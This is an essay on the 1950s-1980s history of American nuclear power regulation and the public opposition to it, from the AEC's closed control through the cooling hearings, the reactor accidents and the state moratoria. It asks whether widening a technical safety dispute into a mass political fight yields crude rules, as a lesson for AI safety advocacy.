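# Public opposition to nuclear power as a precedent for AI safety

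## Who controlled nuclear power before the public fight, and what does widening a conflict mean?

In the 1950s a small group of officials, legislators and companies decided how the United States would build nuclear reactors and how safe those reactors should be. During the 1970s opponents of nuclear power challenged these decisions in courts, state legislatures and referendums, and similar movements arose in other countries. Higher regulatory costs, halts on new plants and abandoned projects followed, though scholars still dispute how much of this the opponents caused. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, now have to decide whether to keep advising companies and governments in private or to make AI's dangers an issue for voters. The nuclear case matters to them because it bears on whether turning a technical safety issue into a mass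 political fight is likely to produce crude rules.

A crude restriction limits a whole activity without sorting it by hazard, while a targeted one limits only an identified hazard. A crude restriction can be too broad, wrongly aimed, or both. If a dog bites a child in a park and the town bans all dogs, the ban is too broad. It removes the danger but also burdens everyone who owns a harmless dog. If pupils fall ill from undercooked chicken in a school canteen and the head teacher forbids parents to send in home-made cakes, the rule is wrongly aimed. It inconveniences fewer people than the dog ban but protects nobody from the chicken. Targeted rules would require a muzzle for dogs that have bitten someone, or a thermometer in the kitchen. A targeted rule can still be very strict, and a broad one may be the best choice while nobody can tell the dangerous cases from the harmless ones.

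### The American arrangement after 1954

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the government a near-total monopoly on atomic energy and created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the US nuclear regulator's own account of its past. A new Atomic Energy Act opened the technology to private companies in 1954. Officials worried more that Britain or the Soviet Union would build a civilian industry first than about the need for electricity, since nuclear power was forecast to become important eventually but not urgently.

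The 1954 law left the AEC in charge of its weapons programme and also made it responsible for promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from them. Walker and Wellock judge that these duties proved incompatible in one agency, and that the AEC slowly damaged its credibility on safety by putting weapons and promotion first. AEC officials did care about safety, if only because an accident could destroy the industry they were trying to start. But they also feared scaring off investors, and Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that the new technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". They had little experience to help them tell necessary requirements from excessive ones. Engineers did not yet know, for example, how years of radiation would affect reactor materials.

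One congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the AEC. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (Walker, 2000) traces the committee, whose members came from both the House and the Senate, to the 1946 Act. The committee sometimes challenged the AEC. Its chairman, Clinton Anderson, had a bitter personal feud with the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and in 1956 two of its Democratic members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants of different designs. The bill failed narrowly. But the dispute was over how fast to build and whether government or industry should do it, and the committee's majority wanted to move faster than the AEC did. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) calls the AEC, the Joint Committee and the electric utilities the "uranium triangle", after the "iron triangle", political scientists'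 term for an agency, a committee and an industry that all gain from keeping things as they are.

Utilities hesitated to commit to nuclear power. Reactors would cost far more than coal plants, and a General Electric manager told the Joint Committee in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful everyone was. Congress addressed the fear of ruinous claims with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required reactor owners to buy private insurance, then about $60 million of cover, added up to $500 million of government indemnity for each accident, and limited total liability to the sum of the two. The Act ensured that some money would be available to injured people, who in exchange lost any claim above the cap. It also required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application to build a power reactor, which gave outsiders a formal place to object.

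To build a plant, a utility first applied to the AEC for a construction permit, describing the site, design, plan of operation and safety features. AEC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed the application separately, and the commissioners decided. The design did not have to be final, as long as the application gave "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. Remaining questions could wait until construction was under way. The company then needed an operating licence before it could load fuel into the finished plant. Benson puts the average review for a construction permit at 14 months, for permits issued before a court ruling changed the procedure in 1971. In January 1955 the AEC announced a programme that offered research in its own laboratories, fixed-sum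 research contracts and seven years' free use of government-owned fuel. Utilities and manufacturers supplied the capital. The utilities were mostly local monopolies, and state commissions usually set their prices high enough to recover approved costs and earn a return on investment, so customers paid for a reactor through their bills over decades.

Under this procedure, a company could spend most of its money on a plant before the AEC had settled every safety question. A new requirement halfway through construction could force the company to tear out finished work. This became a serious problem once requirements began to accumulate and few were ever removed, a pattern critics call a regulatory ratchet.

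The AEC was also largely free to use its advisers as it chose. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with ordinary water-cooled reactors. According to Walker, the advisory committee reported internally that it lacked the information to say the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC withheld this report from both the Joint Committee and the governor of Michigan, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that favours new reactors. Strauss attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the AEC later issued a conditional permit.

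Closed control of nuclear power left room for targeted restrictions, but also for no restriction at all, which matters for any later comparison with the crude results of a public fight. In the Detroit case, experts identified a specific hazard, but the agency that employed them overrode their advice and kept it from the legislators who were supposed to oversee it. The chairman of the advisory committee himself described the finding that a hazard was acceptably low as "a matter of competent judgment", and people outside had no means of testing that judgment.

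### Bringing in the audience

Someone on the losing side of such a decision can try to get more people involved. The classic account of this strategy is *The Semisovereign People* (1960), by the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. He set out the core of the argument in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), an address to his fellow political scientists. If Tom and Dick are in a dispute and Harry joins in, the dispute changes whatever Harry does, because the balance between Tom and Dick no longer settles it. Each new participant changes the balance again. Schattschneider called the number of participants the scope of the conflict, and thought it likely to have a decisive effect on who wins.

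Whoever is winning a small dispute should want to keep it small, because the result can be known in advance if the dispute is confined tightly enough, while whoever is losing should appeal to bystanders, particularly public authority. Schattschneider called the first effort the privatization of conflict and the second its socialization. A reader's summary, Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, reproduces the book's example of a village of 1,000 people in a state of 3.5 million. Moving a village controversy up to the state level multiplies its scope by 3,500, and the newcomers are very unlikely to divide in the same proportions as the villagers.

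Schattschneider presented this as a way of looking at politics and did not think it could be proved. It explains why losers call for help, but not which side the crowd will take or what the crowd will want once it has won. He warns in the book that the original participants may find the consequences of expansion "extremely distasteful". His 1957 address describes another danger, that big conflicts absorb small ones. An engineer who brings a worry about reactor cooling to the public may therefore see it become a minor part of a larger quarrel over industrial growth or over who should hold power. I think this part of his argument bears most directly on crude rules, although he was writing about power and had little to say about how well anyone drafts a regulation.

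### Monopoly, image and venue

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built on Schattschneider to explain why American policy tends to change little for decades and then change suddenly. Nuclear power was their leading case. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their 1993 book, opens by describing how Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter" and two decades later were just as sure that nuclear power was dangerous.

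Their explanation uses three terms. A policy monopoly is a small, stable group that decides an issue with little outside attention, and the uranium triangle is a clear example. A policy image is how people commonly understand the issue, a mixture of fact and feeling. A venue is any institution with the power to decide the issue, such as an agency, a court or a state legislature. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, argue that a monopoly needs a favourable image to survive. As long as people linked reactors with economic progress and technical expertise, they had little reason to question the experts' control.

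Nuclear power's public image was more optimistic than insiders' own expectations. Strauss coined the phrase "too cheap to meter" in 1954, but Walker and Wellock call it a flight of fancy that neither the AEC nor the industry shared. Participants at a 1957 management symposium saw little prospect of quick profits for a decade.

A change in an issue's image can bring in new venues, which can change the image further. Suppose newspapers begin to describe a proposed reactor as a radiation danger to nearby towns. A state legislator with no opinion on reactor engineering may well have one on danger to constituents, and calls a hearing. Witnesses raise worries that the AEC never had to discuss in public, newspapers report them, and a judge or a governor now has grounds to step in. The process can also start with a venue. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones give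 the example of tobacco, where Mississippi's attorney general promoted new legal theories, others copied them, and the industry ended up with a settlement costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

Baumgartner and Jones call this self-reinforcing process positive feedback. It makes cause and effect hard to separate. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it rose together, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can identify which of the three was the primary cause. It is hard to credit or blame protesters for what happened to nuclear power for the same reason. Attention also does not guarantee results, since opponents often weaken a reform at the point of decision.

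Public attention helped build the nuclear monopoly. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011), a textbook chapter on the theory, describes a wave of enthusiasm after the war that led politicians to back the technology and leave the details to specialists. The institutions remained after the enthusiasm faded. Institutions that grow out of a wave of alarm can also outlast it, so a rule drafted in haste may still be in force long after most people stop thinking about the issue.

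Cairney's chapter also gives the best theoretical reason to expect a wide fight to produce blunt rules. It cites the political scientists Roger Cobb and Charles Elder, who argue that an issue reaches the general public only through broad, symbolic goals, because technical discussion puts most people off. A demand to stop reactors reaches more people than a demand for better emergency cooling. However, opponents can also widen a conflict by taking it to a more sympathetic venue, and a court or a congressional committee can follow a technical argument that most of the public would not. How blunt the rules are should therefore depend a good deal on where the newcomers take the fight, as well as on how many there are.

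### Inside game and outside game

Activists describe this choice as one between an inside game and an outside game. The inside game seeks influence through expert advice and private access, as when the AEC's advisers reported their doubts about the Detroit breeder. The outside game uses public pressure, protest and elections. Many campaigns use both, and some tactics fall between them. A lawsuit, for example, takes a dispute away from the agency but can still depend on expert testimony.

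According to Cairney, groups usually try persuasion from within first and look for other audiences when it fails. Members of a closed policy circle expect one another to settle disagreements there, and someone who airs a grievance elsewhere brings in more participants and risks reducing their own influence. An adviser who still hopes to influence later decisions therefore has good reason to keep quiet about a defeat. Critics outside the circle had no such influence to lose, and in the 1950s and 1960s most people who lived near a proposed reactor were outside it.

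## How did nuclear power become a public fight?

For most of the 1960s, those outsiders objected to one plant at a time. Residents fought proposed reactors at Ravenswood in New York City, citing the dense population, and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California, citing the risk of earthquakes. The utilities dropped all three. In *Three Mile Island*, a history of the 1979 accident and the debate before it, Walker (2004) traces the fear of radiation behind these protests to an earlier argument among scientists over fallout from bomb tests.

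Utilities then committed to 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, after ordering 22 in the previous eleven years. Designs grew to as much as 1,100 megawatts when nobody had operated a unit larger than about 200. More communities had a reactor planned nearby, and engineers had less relevant experience to reassure them with. Benson cites a 1973 estimate that opponents contested most licences from about 1968. That may be too high, since Walker finds that most plants from these years met little or no opposition. Both still date the rise in opposition to the late 1960s, a decade before the accident at Three Mile Island.

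### Dissent among the experts

The AEC allowed a nuclear plant to expose a member of the public to at most 0.5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year. It applied this limit to a hypothetical person standing at the plant's boundary day and night. Most plants stayed far below the limit. In 1968 they typically released less than 3 per cent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 per cent in gases.

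In the autumn of 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory funded by the AEC, estimated that there would be 17,000 extra cancer cases a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose of radiation. They later raised the estimate to 32,000. The AEC replied that they had extrapolated from the effects of much higher doses, and that the whole population could not live at the boundary of a plant. Most specialists in radiation protection agreed with the AEC, according to a short history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator. But the AEC was defending a limit that its licensees stayed far below. In June 1971 it proposed design objectives about a hundred times stricter, which many plants already came close to meeting, judging by figures from 1968. Industry protested anyway, and many critics doubted that the AEC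 would enforce the change.

The dispute over emergency cooling did the AEC more harm because the critics had a stronger case. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because the radioactive material in it decays. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core with fresh water or the fuel will melt. AEC experts had relied on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold in whatever a melted core released. In October 1967 an AEC task force reported that a melted core might breach the containment building in the new, larger plants. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested. Meanwhile, the AEC was moving money from safety research to its favoured project, the fast breeder reactor.

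Emergency cooling failed in small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971. Researchers electrically heated a model core nine inches long, let its water escape and injected the emergency coolant. Steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in size, design and plumbing, so the result did not prove that existing systems would fail. The AEC nevertheless tried to keep the result from the public, and withheld it even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, hoping to settle the matter quietly.

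After the news leaked, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of two or three hundred people founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced that the systems were likely to fail in an accident. The AEC then called public hearings to argue the question once instead of in each of more than fifty pending licence cases. The hearings opened in January 1972 and lasted 125 days over eighteen months, by Walker's count. About sixty groups pooled their resources as the National Intervenors. Their lawyer was Myron Cherry of Chicago, and their technical expert was Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had trained in economics. The hearing board spent almost a full day on whether Ford was qualified to question witnesses. When he asked the AEC's head of reactor research which experiments supported the assumptions in its heat calculations, the official repeatedly could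 not recall.

The critics showed that the AEC could not demonstrate that emergency cooling would work, though they did not prove that it would fail. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that the metal cladding around the fuel might swell in an accident and block the water, or turn brittle and shatter. The computer programs used to predict how a cooling system would behave were based on few experiments. Several AEC staff members and laboratory researchers testified that they shared these doubts. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge and a prominent advocate of nuclear power, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he had "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations". Industry lawyers got some of the doubters to admit errors in their figures.

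The final criteria, which the AEC issued in December 1973, closely reflected these doubts. They lowered the highest permitted cladding temperature in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius). Designers had to show that the core could still be cooled if the fuel swelled or ruptured, and their computer analyses had to meet new requirements. The AEC also applied the criteria to reactors it had already licensed, which Benson calls a rare step for a major new requirement. AEC staff expected that some plants would have to cut their output by as much as 20 per cent. Henry Kendall, the physicist who led the Union of Concerned Scientists with Ford, wanted cuts in output of 50 per cent or more and called the changes cosmetic. Industry said they might be prohibitive. A Westinghouse official had told Ford privately that the hearings were having a "good effect"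 on the company, which redesigned its fuel to run cooler in an accident.

It is one of the best examples of a targeted restriction, and it came out of a bitter public proceeding that the regulator had tried to avoid. But the audience was still small, because the hearings got only modest press coverage and the participants argued about steam, metal and computer codes.

### Courts and Congress

Many environmentalists welcomed nuclear power in the mid-1960s because it did not pollute the air as coal did. Their support weakened when the AEC refused to regulate the hot water that plants discharged into rivers. The AEC argued that the 1954 Act covered only radiation, and federal courts agreed, but its refusal made it look indifferent to the environment.

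Congress then passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which from January 1970 required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its actions. The AEC read the Act narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, to take up environmental questions at a licence hearing only if someone raised them, and to put off any such review until March 1971. Opponents of Calvert Cliffs, a two-reactor plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC now had to write its own environmental statement for each plant, covering far more than radiation.

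According to a contemporary account that Benson quotes, reactor licensing stopped for eighteen months while the AEC changed its procedures. Construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average. Applications pending at the time of the ruling took 40 months, and those filed afterwards took 33. Benson warns against blaming the court for all of the delay, because reviews had been getting longer since the late 1960s. The delay affected every applicant, however good or bad its site. Both Calvert Cliffs reactors eventually received their licences.

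James Schlesinger, an economist who became chairman of the AEC that August, decided with his colleagues not to appeal. In October he told nuclear executives and engineers that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political and commercial battles. The AEC's own chairman had now accepted the critics' complaint that the agency was too close to the companies it regulated.

Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, though critics were only one reason. President Nixon had proposed the change in June 1973, chiefly to reorganise the government's energy programmes during an energy crisis. By then much of the industry also wanted it, hoping that a separate regulator would win more public trust and license plants faster. The AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, came to support it too. The Senate tried to add public money for groups that challenged licences. Chet Holifield, a founding member of the Joint Committee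 who was steering the bill through the House, refused for more than a month to appoint negotiators and eventually had the provision removed.

The NRC opened in January 1975 with a staff of about 2,000, nearly all from the AEC's regulatory side. Unlike the AEC, it did not have to promote the industry, but critics had turned against it by the end of the year, when it agreed to speed up its review of plutonium as a reactor fuel. In January 1976 one of its engineers, Robert Pollard, resigned and told a television audience of millions that the Indian Point plant near New York would avoid a major accident in its lifetime only by luck. An internal inquiry found that his superiors had considered his objections and disagreed with them. Within weeks of Pollard's resignation, three engineers left General Electric's nuclear division, calling nuclear power a "technological monster".

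In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee too. The committee had lost a series of legislative fights, and several of its longest-serving members had retired or lost their seats in the 1976 elections. Benson notes that its work went to committees whose members were less friendly to industry. The utilities were the only part of the old "uranium triangle" that remained. Opponents who lost at the NRC could now appeal to several congressional committees as well as to the courts.

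### From the hearing room to the street

The Union of Concerned Scientists felt the cooling hearings had drawn too little attention, so in November 1972 Kendall and Ford asked Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate famous for his campaign for safer cars, to join them. This was Schattschneider's strategy of bringing in the audience, and it worked. Within weeks Nader was warning some three million television viewers about reactor accidents. Walker quotes an estimate that print coverage of nuclear power grew by 400 per cent between 1972 and 1976.

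Nader's demands changed as the audience grew. At a joint press conference in January 1973, he backed the scientists' programme to cut the output of operating plants by up to half and to halt plants in the early stages of construction until the AEC had resolved the safety questions. By November 1974, when he held the Critical Mass '74 conference for 750 activists, he wanted to stop all construction and close existing plants as fast as possible. The audience there groaned when Kendall said he opposed an immediate moratorium and preferred sharp restrictions and a gradual phase-out.

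Kendall sought public support on a specific engineering problem, and within two years the supporters he found thought he was too timid. His own position was not mild, and Nader may have shifted for his own reasons. But other technically minded critics had the same trouble. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist with serious doubts about the AEC, regretted that the debate had narrowed to a choice between abandoning nuclear power and pushing ahead at full speed, which left little room for better safety programmes.

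Mass protests at nuclear building sites began in Europe. In February 1975 several hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in south-western West Germany. Police removed them, but days later more than 20,000 people retook the site, and protesters held it for months. Many were farmers and wine growers who feared that vapour from the cooling towers would reduce the sunlight reaching their vines. Students from nearby Freiburg and people from across the French border joined them. Their central demand was local, to stop this one plant, which was never built.

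The example impressed activists in New England. In May 1977 about 2,000 people, trained in non-violence, demonstrated against two proposed reactors at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and occupied the site. Police arrested more than 1,400 of them for trespassing. One of their leaders called Seabrook and nuclear power in general "life and death issues". Groups in Indiana, Oklahoma, Alabama and California soon copied the protesters' tactics.

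The wider American movement also drew in people with other objections, and a better cooling system would have satisfied few of them. Some church bodies thought it immoral to leave radioactive waste and other risks to later generations. Followers of the economist E. F. Schumacher objected to any technology so large and centralised, and Walker credits them with much of the movement's leadership, energy and money. Others associated reactors with bombs. In a 1975 poll, 39 per cent of Americans thought that a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", which is impossible with the weakly enriched fuel these reactors used.

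### Two accidents

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water on 28 March 1979, twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. Pumps stopped, the reactor shut down, and a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure failed to close. The operators thought it had shut because they relied on a control panel light that showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal. Water poured out for more than two hours. The emergency cooling system came on automatically within minutes, as designed, but the operators misread the water level and turned the system down. About half the core melted.

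The containment held. Large amounts of chemically inert radioactive gas escaped, but very little iodine-131, which is far more dangerous and collects in the thyroid gland. The core held an estimated 64 million curies of it (a curie is a unit of radioactivity), and less than 20 escaped. Most later studies found no measurable rise in cancer. The most thorough followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant, and Walker calls its evidence for that conclusion strong but not definitive. But a team at the University of North Carolina linked the releases to leukaemia and lung cancer.

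The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed mistakes on both sides of the 1972 argument. Critics had been wrong to say that a meltdown would inevitably breach the containment, and regulators had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who ran it. Operators at an Ohio plant had faced the same stuck valve in 1977 and closed it in time, but nobody had made sure that the Pennsylvania crew learned from them. For days after the accident, officials gave out confused and contradictory reports, including a false alarm about an explosive hydrogen bubble in the reactor. On 6 May, some 65,000 to 75,000 people marched in Washington in the largest American protest against nuclear power up to that time. The accident also led to extensive new rules.

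The Chernobyl disaster, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986 the crew of the plant's fourth reactor switched off the emergency cooling for a test and withdrew nearly all the control rods, which limit the nuclear reaction. The reaction grew out of control, and explosions blew the roof off the building, which had no containment strong enough to withstand them. About 7 million curies of iodine-131 escaped. Thirty-one workers and firefighters died soon afterward, and the authorities permanently resettled about 130,000 people. Doctors found some 1,800 cases of thyroid cancer among children in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia between 1990 and 1999. Early forecasts of eventual cancer deaths ranged from a few thousand to more than 100,000.

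American reactors had containment buildings and physical properties that ruled out this kind of runaway. The NRC's head of reactor regulation told a Senate committee that no immediate rule changes were necessary (Tomain and Burton, 1987, *Nuclear Transition*). Tomain and Burton argue that Americans had already lost faith in nuclear power in the years between the two accidents.

### What the public thought, and what the experts thought

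Ordinary Americans had supported nuclear power through nearly all of this. In 1956, 69 per cent said they would have no fear of a plant in their own community. In August 1975, after the cooling hearings and the break-up of the AEC, 63 per cent wanted more nuclear power and 19 per cent did not. Voters in seven states rejected anti-nuclear ballot measures in 1976. In a Gallup poll that June, 71 per cent thought it important to build more plants, but 40 per cent wanted existing plants to cut back until the government imposed stricter safety rules. Some people must have held both views, and a targeted programme would have suited them.

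Public support for building more nuclear plants fell quickly after Three Mile Island. In a *New York Times* and CBS poll in July 1977, 69 per cent of respondents approved and 21 per cent disapproved. A week after the accident, 46 per cent approved and 41 per cent disapproved. Support for a plant in the respondent's own community fell from 55 to 38 per cent, and opposition rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Even so, 65 per cent told Gallup that they opposed closing every reactor. After Chernobyl, only about a third of Americans approved of building more plants. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, reviewed fifty years of research in *Nuclear Cognition*, which cautions that most people think about the subject only when a pollster asks and that few hold strong opinions. The polls therefore probably reflect what people associated with reactors more than what they would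 have fought for.

The accident had left support for nuclear power almost intact among specialists. In October 1980, Cohen and Lichter surveyed 472 people they judged most influential in American nuclear policy, and 274 replied (*Nuclear Power*, 1983). Of the outside experts, 95 per cent wanted to continue developing nuclear power and 69 per cent wanted to do so rapidly. A separate survey of 279 energy scientists gave nearly identical results. All twelve leaders of environmental and anti-nuclear groups who replied wanted to halt development at once, and two-thirds of them wanted to dismantle existing plants. Eighty-three per cent of the activists considered accidental release of radioactivity a very serious problem, compared with at most 15 per cent of any other group.

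The groups also disagreed about whether nuclear power was mainly a moral or a technical question. Most of the activists rated moral considerations very important, while only a third said the same of scientific ones. In the nuclear industry, 87 per cent rated engineering considerations very important and 20 per cent said the same of moral ones. Cohen and Lichter conclude that more cost-benefit studies would not have changed the activists' minds.

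The gap is real, but the survey probably makes the case for nuclear power look stronger than it is. Cohen and Lichter chose experts for their influence, including scientists at national laboratories and consultants to firms that served the industry. Many of them depended on nuclear power for a living. Twelve activists is also a very small sample. More importantly, experts' broad support for the technology did not mean they thought its regulator was doing a good job. In 1972, for example, Weinberg favoured nuclear power but thought a particular safety rule was inadequate.

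### Who opened the closed circle?

Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, use the term "subsystem collapse" for a change that lets people unfriendly to an industry intervene decisively in its regulation. To study such changes, they followed nuclear power and seven other issues across the twentieth century. They coded entries in the *Readers' Guide*, an index to popular magazines, and in the *New York Times*, and compared them with records of Congress, regulatory data and share prices. They found that the press tends to focus on one image of an issue at a time, so coverage can swing from mostly favourable to mostly hostile even when the underlying facts have changed little. Their analysis mostly compares trends over time, which can establish the order of events but gives weaker evidence about their causes.

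Mass opinion on nuclear power was the last thing to shift. Expert dissent and contested licences came in the late 1960s, followed by the Calvert Cliffs ruling and a new AEC chairman in 1971, a surge in press coverage from 1972, and site occupations from 1975. A clear majority of Americans still wanted more reactors until March 1979, by which time the AEC and the Joint Committee no longer existed. A few hundred scientists, lawyers and organisers, along with some judges and members of Congress, had broken up the uranium triangle without the support of a majority of the public.

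It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to activists. Cohen and Lichter think they gained something close to a veto, thanks to sympathetic journalists and a vocal minority of scientists, but their survey did not test that explanation. Records of the licence hearings suggest that activists had less power. A 1979 study by the economist Linda Cohen, which Benson summarises, found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections and upheld only four major ones. Cases with objections about accidents still took eleven months longer than others. She attributed the delays mainly to regulators' uncertainty about reactor safety, and found little sign that opponents could stall a licence by procedural tricks.

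The AEC's conduct gave opponents most of their material. It hid the Idaho tests, and its head of reactor research forbade scientists working on emergency cooling to discuss their results with the regulatory staff. It also announced a nuclear waste site in a Kansas salt mine without a thorough geological study, and the state's geologist was proved right about the site's flaws. The NRC grew out of the AEC and has little reason to exaggerate its faults, yet the NRC's official history concludes that the AEC's haste over emergency cooling strengthened the charge that it put promoting nuclear power before safety.

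Yet the AEC had also hidden its advisers' doubts about the Detroit breeder reactor in 1956, and it kept its monopoly for another fifteen years. By 1971 reactors were much larger, which made a potential accident more serious, and a new environmental law gave judges requirements to enforce. Opponents now had the skill to use both, and the AEC's errors began to damage it once these opponents could find them. If the AEC had published the Idaho results in the spring of 1971, Cherry would still have fought it, because he wanted to end nuclear power altogether, but it would probably have kept the confidence of people like Weinberg, who wanted nuclear power to continue.

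## What restrictions came out of the fight, and how blunt were they?

With the AEC's monopoly gone, opponents of nuclear power took their case to state legislatures and voters. California was the first large test. In June 1976 its voters rejected a measure that could have closed every reactor in the state, but its legislature had already passed a milder one, which still stops utilities from starting new plants.

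### California in 1976

Backers of Proposition 15, the stricter measure, called it a set of safety conditions, while opponents called it a ban in disguise. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976) sets out its terms. Congress would have had to repeal the Price-Anderson Act's limit on compensation for an accident. The state legislature would also have had to find, by a two-thirds vote, that safety systems such as emergency cooling had been proven effective by tests on similar systems in actual operation, and that radioactive waste had no reasonable chance of escaping through earthquake, theft, war or any other cause the legislators thought possible. Unless all these conditions were met, nobody could start a new reactor after June 1979, and existing ones would have had to cut their output to 60 per cent, then by a further 10 per cent a year, leaving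 California with no nuclear power by June 1987.

Part of this addressed a real safety problem, since the AEC's own hearings had shown how little anyone knew about emergency cooling. But a utility could not have met the conditions by running a better plant. Only Congress could lift the compensation limit, which it had renewed by a large majority six months earlier, and a little over a third of the state's legislators could have blocked the safety findings.

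On 8 June voters rejected Proposition 15 by 4.05 million to 1.95 million. Utilities and reactor manufacturers had $7 million to campaign against it, while its supporters had $1 million. Pacific Gas and Electric, the state's largest nuclear utility, concluded in *California's Proposition 15*, its account of the victory, that voters found the measure too drastic. The company had an interest in thinking so, but its reading fits the national polls of that summer, in which many people wanted both more plants and stricter rules. Hensler and Hensler's survey of California voters, reported in *Evaluating nuclear power*, found that voters' opinions were most closely related to how likely they thought radioactive waste was to harm future generations.

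Six days before the vote on Proposition 15, the legislature had passed three bills restricting new nuclear plants. Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, says the bills were meant to reduce the proposition's appeal and would have lapsed if it had passed. One barred new plants that needed their used fuel reprocessed (chemically treated to recover uranium and plutonium) until the federal government had approved a way of doing it. Another held up new plants until the state had studied whether to put reactors underground. The most important stopped the state's Energy Commission from certifying any new plant until the federal government had approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". Plants already running or well under construction were exempt, so the two reactors at Diablo Canyon could still open in 1985 and 1986.

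Waste was a real problem. Until 1974 officials had assumed that industry would reprocess all used fuel, so nobody had developed a permanent place to put it. It was piling up in pools designed for short-term storage, and every new reactor would add more. Even so, the law was blunt, because it stopped new reactors regardless of design and did nothing about the fuel already in the pools or the risk of a meltdown.

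The utilities also had no way to comply, because only the federal government could approve a disposal method. The condition looked modest in 1976, when a legislative committee wrote that the bills required only that the federal government choose and accept a method. But the Energy Commission has never been able to make the required finding, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis of a bill to study new reactors. The halt has lasted fifty years because the federal government has not met the condition.

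### Why the states could not be more precise

Minnesota had tried a targeted rule first. It set stricter limits than the AEC's on radioactive discharges from a plant at Monticello, and the owner sued. A federal appeals court struck the limits down, reading the Atomic Energy Act as giving the federal government sole control over radiation hazards from reactors.

California's two largest private utilities used the same argument against the 1976 laws. They won in the trial court and lost on appeal, and in 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the halt. Justice Byron White wrote, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that the federal government has sole authority over nuclear safety. A state therefore cannot regulate how a company builds or runs a reactor, or halt new ones on safety grounds. But states had always decided what kinds of power plant they needed and could afford. California argued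 that nuclear power was a bad investment because, without a disposal site, the storage pools might fill up and force reactors to close. Its legislators had prepared for this challenge with a committee report that called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The Court accepted this economic purpose and declined to look for another.

Tarlock, a law professor, welcomed the result but called the reasoning a fiction because safety and cost can't really be separated here. A disposal site is valuable because the waste is dangerous. He also pointed out that the outcome depended on careful drafting, so other states' laws might not be upheld.

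Under the ruling, a state could refuse all new reactors on economic grounds, but it would lose in court if it required a better valve or lower emissions. Tomain and Burton treat the case as the best example of power over nuclear energy moving from Washington to the states, but the states gained only the power to approve or refuse reactors. Even a state legislator who understood emergency cooling had no lawful way to write rules for it, which probably explains the bluntness of state laws more than public ignorance of engineering does.

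### The other states

Rhode Island had restricted new plants in 1974, and twelve more states followed it and California, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026). Few of these laws, usually called moratoria, were simple bans. *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell 2006), a memo for Wisconsin's legislature, describes laws in twenty states, using a wider definition that includes limits on what utilities can charge customers. Only Minnesota prohibited new plants outright. Eleven states required some finding about waste, and at least nine required approval by voters or the legislature.

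The conditions varied a good deal between states. Connecticut, like California, required an approved method of disposal. West Virginia required a disposal site that had been operating for two years. Wisconsin also made the utility show that a reactor would be cheaper for customers than the alternatives, a sensible test for any power plant. Pennsylvania's law required a finding that a comparable coal plant could not meet environmental laws or would cost more. This made coal the default, which anyone worried about public health would hesitate to do.

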